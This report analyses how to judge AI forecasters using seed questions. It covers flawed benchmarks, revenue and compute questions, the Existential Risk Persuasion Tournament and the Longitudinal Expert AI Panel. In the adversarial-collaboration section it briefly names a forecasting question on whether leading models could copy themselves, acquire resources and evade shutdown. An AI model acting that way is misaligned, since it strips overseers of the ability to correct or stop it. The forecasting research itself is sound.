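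Flaws in SWE-bench Verified affect how one should judge the forecasters. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a strong model often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The median forecast was 88%, so it could be right only if models also passed about 22 faulty problems, which would mostly require having seen the answers in training. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it checked had seen answers in training.

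Respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified may have judged the models' ability correctly and lost points because they did not know the test was faulty. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records that the project's scenario also overestimated the benchmark, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a panel of engineers found 249. Some had tests so loose that an incomplete repair would pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken ones. The Decoder's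 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

Other figures change because the method for calculating them changes. METR, the research group that built RE-Bench, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It gives the model about 230 tasks and fits a curve of success rate against task length. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly penalized steep curves. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

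Other defensible statistical choices move the figure further. For Claude Opus 4.6 the corrected horizon was just under 12 hours. Excluding public tasks gives 7 hours and 11 minutes, and fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success can only improve the model's record, yet it lowers the horizon from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve becomes steeper. Human times for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. An expert asked to forecast METR's next figure therefore has to guess METR's statistical choices as well as the model's ability.

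ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day in September, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember. The Standard harness treats all models alike and leaves each to decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which is how OpenAI designed the model to work. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

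Both numbers are correct, so a question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" could refer to either, and the difference between them is larger than any expert's likely error. AI Digest's own questions allowed any system that worked within realistic deployment constraints, so its rule would probably have led to 99.9%. Many people would have considered 62.7% the fair comparison with other models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model in July, so an expert who had read it might have asked which harness the question referred to.

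Developers' launch announcements are a poor source for settling seed questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% figure, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports Fortune's finding that five figures in the announcement changed after publication. The FrontierMath score it listed for a competitor's model went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so an analyst who settled a seed question from that page would have needed to record when they read it.

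### Revenue: a firm fact with a loose definition

The low revenue forecast struck Epoch AI most, and it was low partly because the question used an outdated starting value. AI Digest asked for annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from the better starting value would have given at most $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

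Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the year's total. Cotra forecast about $17 billion and at first blamed her miss on this mistake, since the companies' total for 2025 was close to that figure. She then realized that she had actually got her forecast by multiplying AI Digest's starting value by a growth rate. Epoch AI found that nine of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to full-year revenue, and 22 could have referred to either.

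AI Digest determined the revenue outcome from press reports, company statements and its own judgment. xAI bought the social network X in 2025, so AI Digest had to estimate how much of the merged company's revenue came from AI.

Better figures are now available for Anthropic, one of the three companies. It applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts revenue for the second quarter of 2026 alone at $11.56 billion, and notes that the filing's space for run-rate revenue, another name for the annualized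 figure, is still blank.

In these filed numbers, Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of June 2026 depends heavily on the definition used. The table gives four figures for it.

| Definition | Revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Last full calendar year (2025) | $4.6 billion |
| Last twelve months | $19.7 billion |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026, times four | $46.2 billion |

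Only the first two are amounts that customers paid over a year. An analyst should ask for revenue in a stated period, as a company reports it to a regulator, and leave any annualizing to the experts.

### Which compute facts are firm

AI Digest did not ask about compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building or running AI systems. Compute is a natural subject for seeds because AI forecasts often rest on it, but the best-known figure, training compute, is one of the weakest seeds. Developers of closed models rarely publish it, so outside analysts estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed the training run achieved, and the run's duration.

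Suppose an analyst believes that a company trained a model on 50,000 to 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% of each chip's top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The total could then be anywhere from 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶ operations, a tenfold range. If the "true answer" to a seed is that uncertain, an expert's score on it mostly measures agreement with the analyst.

| Compute figure | Where it comes from | Use as a seed |
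|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a closed model | Outside estimates | No |
| Number of chips a company owns | Announcements and press reports | Rarely |
| Speed and power draw of a chip | Manufacturer's data sheet | Firm, but anyone can look it up |
| Data-center revenue of a listed chipmaker | Quarterly accounts | Yes |
| An AI company's spending on compute | Filed accounts, where they exist | Yes |
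| Power that a permit allows a data center | Public records | Yes |
| Power or compute actually running there | Mostly outside estimates | Only with a named source and date |

Spending is the firmest measure of how much compute an AI company uses. In its filing, Anthropic reports spending $8,945 million on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 55% of revenue. Its supply contracts are less useful. Kahawatungu puts the total for those with named suppliers at roughly $637 billion, but some of the amounts are upper limits on future spending.

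A data center's permit or grid connection is a solid fact, but it is harder to determine how much of the site is working on a given day. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for compute at a single data center has doubled every seven months. At that pace, a two-month disagreement over when a site opened changes the record by about a fifth. An analyst can still ask experts what figure Epoch AI will list on a stated date, as long as everyone understands that the experts are forecasting an estimate.

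### Three model questions

The following questions suit a panel that meets in mid-December 2026. Experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each.

> What will be the median score, in percent, on the Semi-Private set with the Standard harness among AI models that are on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard at noon UTC on 30 June 2027 but were not there at noon UTC on 15 December 2026?
>
> The question resolves using only copies of the leaderboard saved at those two times, so later corrections don't count. Each model gets one score, its highest at any reasoning setting, and models without a Standard score are excluded. If the number of models is even, the median is the average of the middle two. The question is dropped if fewer than five models qualify or if ARC Prize has changed the tasks.

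The question asks for the median because a single release can decide the best score, which AI Digest always asked for, and that score may soon reach 100%. The median of all new models depends on several companies and on how quickly weaker models catch up. It also depends on which models ARC Prize chooses to test, which is luck from the experts' point of view.

The compute question uses a chipmaker's accounts.

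> How much data center revenue, in billions of US dollars, will Nvidia report for the first quarter of its fiscal year 2028 (roughly February to April 2027)?
>
> The question resolves to the figure in Nvidia's first earnings release for that quarter, regardless of later restatements. If Nvidia changes what the category includes, the question resolves to the figure under the old definition, or is void if the company doesn't give one. It is also void if no release appears by 31 July 2027.

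Nvidia publishes its own forecast for the next quarter, so the question asks about the quarter after that, for which an expert cannot copy the company's number. The analyst should give experts the revenue figures for the past eight quarters. Revenue depends on both the number of chips sold and their price, and it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the question tests judgment about spending on AI hardware more than about computing power.

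The third question is about deployment.

> What revenue will Anthropic report for January to March 2027, in millions of US dollars? The answer is the total revenue for those three months, not annualized, in the first document Anthropic files with the SEC that gives that figure. Revenue from companies Anthropic has bought counts if the filing includes it. The question will be dropped if no such document appears by 30 June 2027.

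The sheet for this question should list the filed revenue for 2024, 2025 and each quarter of 2026 so far, so that respondents don't start from an old press report, as AI Digest's did. The analyst should measure the answers on a logarithmic scale, because revenue that more than doubles in a quarter can produce very long upper ranges. A strong new model could raise all three answers together, so they count for somewhat less than three independent seeds. To limit this overlap, the compute question uses Nvidia's accounts, even though Anthropic's own compute bill appears in the same filing as its revenue.

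## Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI Digest's respondents mostly came through a newsletter, and the organizers scored them on a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run between June and October 2022, was closer to a real elicitation on AI risk. The same people forecast AI benchmark scores a few years ahead and the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100. Some of the near-term questions have now resolved, so researchers can check whether the people who did well on them held different views about the long run. This comparison is the most direct evidence available on whether seed questions would identify credible judges of a danger that nobody has yet seen.

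### Two groups and an eightfold disagreement

The institute recruited 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, and the others on biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. The organizers set 172 questions, with dates from the mid-2020s to 2100.

Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, which the organizers later merged for another round of argument. Participants voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers intended the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

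The forecasts moved only a little during the tournament. The median AI expert began with a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and ended at 3%. The median superforecaster went from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' final estimate was about eight times as high. The final medians come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute. Here a catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

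| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Gaps like these matter to people who rely on the forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for future biological disasters, where the two groups also disagreed, and its conclusions about the value of research depend heavily on which group's figure it uses. A test that showed which forecasters to believe would settle such cases.

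Neither the experts nor the superforecasters on the panel were a representative sample. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cite dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. They also quote the report's finding that 42% of experts, against 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risks unusual attention. The experts who stayed through months of debate may have been more worried about these risks than other experts. Some superforecasters declined to join because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, so selection may have raised the estimates in both groups.

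### The near-term results

By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

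| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology because they were more optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. They were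 right about AI and wrong about climate technology, a difference that does not show up in a score combining the two subjects.

Across all the questions, the most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile of the panel.

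Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. This median only weakly outperformed the no-change rule and did not outperform the trend rule.

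The success of those rules is a warning to analysts choosing calibration questions. If an analyst had weighted forecasters by their accuracy on these 38 questions, a formula with no knowledge of AI would have received as much weight as a typical expert. People who habitually expect things to go on as before would also have done well, and the dispute over AI risk is largely about whether things will.

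### Accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100

The institute compared each participant's near-term accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates. It found no consistent link between accuracy and any particular view of the long run.

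A simple identity shows what this means for performance weighting. For any set of weights,

weighted average − plain average = r × v × s

Here r is the correlation between people's weights and their estimates, s is the standard deviation of the estimates, and v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Suppose s is 10 percentage points and the weights vary moderately, with v equal to 1. If r is 0.05, weighting moves the group's average by half a percentage point, which is very little when some people say 0.1% and others 25%.

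The classical model often gives much more uneven weights. If two people out of 169 shared all the weight, v would be about 9, and the same correlation would move the average by 4.6 points. With no real link between accuracy and opinion, the direction of that move would depend on which two people scored highest. Moderate weights would therefore have changed the tournament's long-run estimates little, and any large change from extreme weights would have been mostly luck.

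The correlation compares short-run accuracy with people's beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows which of those beliefs are true, so it doesn't rule out a link between accuracy and being right about 2100. The result still counts somewhat against the idea that skill transfers strongly to long-run forecasts. If good near-term forecasters were much closer to the truth about 2100, their median should differ from everyone else's, unless the others were already about right or erred equally in both directions.

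But a weak test would also be likely to produce a correlation near zero. With 169 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero is about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck in the scores widens the plausible range further. If scores on a second set of 38 questions correlated at only 0.3 with scores on the first, a true correlation of 0.28 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15. The problem is worse when participants are nearly equal in skill, because the differences between their scores are then mostly luck. The panel consisted of proven forecasters and of specialists who had volunteered for months of work, so it left out most of the people whom such a test can easily identify as poor forecasters.

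Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and their outcomes shared a cause. Strong language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and their successors did well at the olympiad. The experts assigned each of these four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, but that assumes the outcomes were independent. If all four reflect a single surprise about language models, the evidence is closer to the ratios' geometric mean, about 2.8 to 1.

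There was also little difference for any score to measure, because people who disagreed about 2100 mostly agreed about 2024. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made this point before the questions resolved, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found few near-term questions on which their median forecasts differed much. He correctly expected a "muddy picture". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise report that people who saw a high AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Groups that give the same forecast get the same score whatever happens. AI Digest's respondents with early and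 late dates for human-level AI had tied for a similar reason.

### Scoring people on what others will say

The organizers could not pay participants in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. The closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the participant's score.

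The idea comes from *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a design paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022). They wanted to avoid a trade-off in which questions relevant to existential risk take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly have doubtful relevance. In their version, the organizer randomly splits accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. If both teams study the same evidence carefully, a team's best guess about the truth is also its best guess about the other team's answer. Honest effort is therefore a stable strategy, and feedback arrives within days.

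Other strategies can be stable too. If forecasters all expect each other to say 1%, then 1% is the winning answer whatever the evidence. The design paper recommends ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. It also describes scores based on other people's opinions as a "silver standard", to be treated warily and trusted only when they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real outcomes. In short-run experiments, people who predicted others' opinions well were also more accurate about events, but there is no such evidence for the long run.

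In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares all participants with the highest-scoring fifth of each group.

| AI risk by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Choosing experts this way would have cut the AI experts' extinction estimate to about a twelfth of its value, though that figure comes from only five people. Choosing participants by near-term accuracy would have made no consistent difference. Hadshar adds that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with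 one another, so they may have known their colleagues' habits.

The score can also favor low estimates because of how it is calculated. Suppose two participants each assume that everyone thinks as they do. Carla puts the risk of extinction at 0.4% and David at 5%, and each predicts their own figure for both groups. Carla is almost exactly right about the superforecasters' 0.38% and 2.6 percentage points too low about the experts' 3%. David is 4.6 points too high about the superforecasters and 2 points too high about the experts. Carla gets the better score, and she would get the same score if the true risk were 5%, because the score doesn't depend on the true risk.

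Something similar happened in the tournament. People with strong concerns about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors read as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when there is little danger of embarrassing feedback. That could be a reason to discount the worried participants' forecasts, but predicting what colleagues think is a different skill from predicting AI. When most of a field is wrong about a danger, the people who see it first will do badly at guessing what the field thinks.

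### Near-term facts and unprecedented systems

One argument for using near-term calibration questions for AI risk is that long-run estimates depend partly on near-term beliefs. People who think AI poses little danger this century often think so because they expect slow progress, and benchmark results are evidence about that. Superforecasters accepted this connection. In the tournament, the 78 who also answered a later survey gave a median chance of 0.225% that AI causes extinction by 2100. In the survey, they gave 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Someone who underestimated every AI benchmark has probably also underestimated the chance that it arrives by then.

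Dropping seed questions would not give analysts a better test. They would have to weight everyone equally or rely on reputation, which has been a poor guide to calibration. The public's low scores show that near-term questions can detect carelessness. Someone who gives badly wrong ranges for next year's events, despite having good data, has given no reason to trust their forecasts for 2100.

The strongest opposing argument starts from the same survey. If everyone agreed that such AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters would put the risk at 1% and the experts at 6%. The ratio between the groups would shrink only from nine to six, so most of the disagreement concerns what happens after powerful AI exists. No benchmark result can show whether that AI will pursue goals its makers didn't intend, or whether governments and companies will react in time.

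The questions also differ in form. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that tournament questions, unlike real situations, have well-defined parameters. A forecaster who is good at predicting whether a defined number will pass a given threshold may have no special skill at deciding which thresholds matter or imagining a mechanism without precedent.

Early data may also fail to distinguish very different futures. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts at the same value and rate but levels off at 100, the first will be 4 after two years and the second about 3.9, a difference that measurement error could hide. After ten years they will be 1,024 and 91. Two forecasters who each expected one of these curves would have nearly equal near-term scores, but their ten-year forecasts would differ by a factor of eleven. Karger gave this as a possible reason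 why the camps' near-term forecasts looked so alike.

Skill at estimating small probabilities is also hard to test. Suppose one person gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 3% chance and another gives each 0.38%, the two groups' figures for extinction. If none of the first 38 disasters happens, the evidence favors the lower figure by less than 3 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 112 disasters that don't happen. Ordinary seed questions, with answers in the middle of the scale, don't test this skill, and everyone may be bad at it. When the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. After the same people saw a list of probabilities for other unlikely events, their median was one in 30 million.

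Short-run accuracy therefore looks more useful for excluding careless people than for choosing between careful ones who disagree. Even excluding them may not change the risk estimate, since the public was much less accurate on near-term questions but still gave an estimate within the range of the two selected groups.

For its follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about that risk. The concerned half put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the skeptical half put it at 0.1%. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to Karger, they expected the best such question to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

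One question shows why the figure is so small. The question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics said that a yes would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only a 1% chance. For their beliefs to be consistent, a no must lower their estimate to about 0.09%, so the answer they expected would barely change their view. Such a question may be valuable for public debate, since a yes would alarm both sides, but it makes a poor seed because the result probably won't distinguish between forecasters.

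The skeptics and the concerned group both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance to a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when the danger comes. A calibration question that resolves within a few years can test this only if the two groups expect different things to happen in those years.

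The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes some on which the groups did differ. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and experts 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' Brier score will be better by only 0.008. If he has, the experts' will be better by 0.15. The result would also depend on one person's opinion. Other questions due that year concern spending on computer research, employment and the size of the software industry, which are more closely related to AI's effects on society than test scores are. The institute plans to compare accuracy on the 2030 questions with accuracy in 2024 and again with accuracy in 2050. This will be the first check on whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight or 28.

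## Seed questions that resolve after the elicitation in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's organizers questioned people in 2022 and had answers to 38 questions by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, should produce answers much faster. It has surveyed the same people about once a month since June 2025, and the institute plans to continue until at least mid-2028. The surveys combine questions about the next year or so with questions about 2030, 2040 or later. The short-run questions could serve as prospective seeds, since their answers don't exist yet and nobody can look them up.

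### The panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) invited the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement, the panel has 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. It also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute ties their pay to accuracy, using scoring rules under which they can expect to earn most by stating what they believe.

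The experts disagree enough for weights to matter. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in forecasts to differences between individuals and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Profession explains little of the disagreement. When the institute compared the four kinds of expert in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

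Murphy and colleagues hope to use short-run accuracy much as an analyst would use accuracy on seed questions. Policymakers can't wait until 2040 to find out whose forecasts for that year were right, so they might rely on the people who have been most accurate so far. The institute has promised to identify those people as questions resolve, starting with the questions that resolved at the end of 2025. As of early October 2026, it does not seem to have published any accuracy scores for panelists, although its survey reports compare a few forecasts with later news.

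### From an equal-weight answer to a weighted one

To weight the panel's experts, an analyst would first put target and seed questions in the same survey. The panel's ninth survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), had both. One target question asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. One seed question asked what total losses cybercrime victims would report to the FBI in 2026, after reporting nearly $21 billion in 2025.

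The analyst would then publish an equal-weight estimate immediately, because decision-makers need a number before any scores exist. The institute already does this by reporting medians, weighting experts unequally only to correct for who accepted the invitation. Once enough short-run questions have resolved, the analyst would score each expert and publish a performance-weighted target estimate alongside the original.

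Conditional questions can take longer to score than their dates suggest. The median expert predicted cybercrime losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI will probably publish its total in 2027, but nobody will know which forecast to score until the end of 2030. An analyst who wants weights sooner has to also ask for an unconditional forecast.

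Prospective seeds also give the analyst a new way to bias the result, perhaps unintentionally. The analyst knows which experts gave high estimates of the risk months before the scores arrive. A monthly panel produces dozens of short-run questions, and different selections would favor different experts. The analyst should therefore publish the list of seeds, the scoring rule and any cut-off along with the equal-weight answer.

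Panelists also see one another's results as the institute releases them, and they may shift their forecasts toward the group's. That could improve the forecasts, but later scores would then partly measure how well someone copies the group. An analyst could avoid this by scoring only each person's first answer to a question.

The panel's questions would need one change for the classical model, which uses 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Where panelists give a range, they state 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The calibration test still works with these, using four bins that should each hold 25% of the true answers, but it shows only whether an expert's middle range is about right, not whether true answers fall beyond the expert's extremes too often, which matters more when the target is a catastrophe.

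### A coding forecast overtaken within weeks

In the fourth survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the 2026 question will resolve to at least 33%, so AI had reached the median expert's 2030 level five years early.

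The result is less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader commented on the post that the set held only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, the best earlier models had solved one each, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two.

With so few problems, luck can change the score considerably. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about 16% of the time. The institute's conclusion implies that the best result on any quarterly set counts, and if the same model attempted four such sets, it would reach 33% on at least one of them about half the time. An expert could have judged AI ability well and still forecast too low by not allowing for the effect of luck over several attempts.

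The early result of 33% is only a lower bound on the final figure, so it isn't yet enough to weight the experts. Anyone whose 75% quantile was below 33% has already missed, but the analyst can't rank the others until the year is over. The institute wrote that it was excited to find the most accurate forecasters on such questions and "see what they believe about other topics". The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so this seed question may well favor people who expect fast progress everywhere.

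### A horizon forecast that separated nobody

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists forecast METR's time horizon for an 80% chance of success, a stricter measure than the 50% horizon. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours on this measure when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts.

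| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey was still open, so anyone who answered in the last three days could have known the new record. An analyst would have to discard those answers or score them separately.

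The three groups' forecasts differ by only half an hour for 2026, but by nine years on when the horizon will reach eight hours. If no model beats the May record by December, the public's median will be the closest, six minutes off, but that would not be a reason to trust the public's forecast about 2037.

The seed question would have been better with a later date. The median expert's 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months from the start of the survey, and at that pace the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert said 2030, so the experts seem to expect progress to slow after 2026 (although the two medians may come from different people). By the end of 2027, steady doubling would give about 11 hours, whereas a slower path to eight hours in 2030 would give a little over four. A question about the end of 2027 would separate people who expect a slowdown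 from people who don't, but it would take another year to resolve.

### What the wait costs

Even questions written to be resolvable can take years to resolve. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI from the prediction site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counts 69 of the 111 questions as unambiguously resolved by June 2023, which left more than a third without a clear answer after about four years.

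Experts change their minds before the seed questions resolve. In the first survey, panelists judged how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. When they answered again nine months later, 15% had raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% had lowered it by more than one. Much of this movement doesn't show in the averages, which rose by only 0.2 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Weighting the old answers would therefore count opinions that a quarter of the panel had largely given up. The analyst should ask the target question again just before applying the weights, and also publish a new equal-weight answer so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the weights.

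According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), repeated answers may also show which experts update most appropriately when new evidence arrives. One way to check this doesn't require known outcomes. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next month should raise it now, so someone who raises the same estimate in survey after survey is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence. But someone who never changes a wrong estimate will pass this check.

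Some panelists drop out before their seed questions resolve and their forecasts can be weighted. Only 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and the eighth survey, compared with 399 on the panel at its launch, though some of the others may have joined late or skipped a month. Dropout matters if the people who leave differ from those who stay, as they do among the political scientists whom Bright Line Watch surveys about American democracy. Little found in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* that experts who had completed only one or two surveys were the most pessimistic and the least accurate, while those who had completed ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate. If AI experts behave the same way, a panel's estimate of risk will fall over time simply because the more pessimistic members stop answering.

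Seed questions that resolve sooner have a different problem, because over a few months it is hard to forecast more accurately than a trend line. Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench forecasts in AI Digest's survey partly to respondents not extending the existing trend. Such seeds mostly reward people for extending the trend. An analyst can detect this by scoring a simple trend rule as if it were another panelist. If the rule earns one of the highest weights, the seeds have not tested expertise, and the analyst should keep the equal-weight answer until later questions resolve.

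### When the wording misses the point

Strict resolution rules make scoring possible, but they can make a question resolve in a way that doesn't match what the experts meant. The median expert in the ninth survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. An expert who had expected governments to step in soon was largely right but got no credit for it in the scoring.

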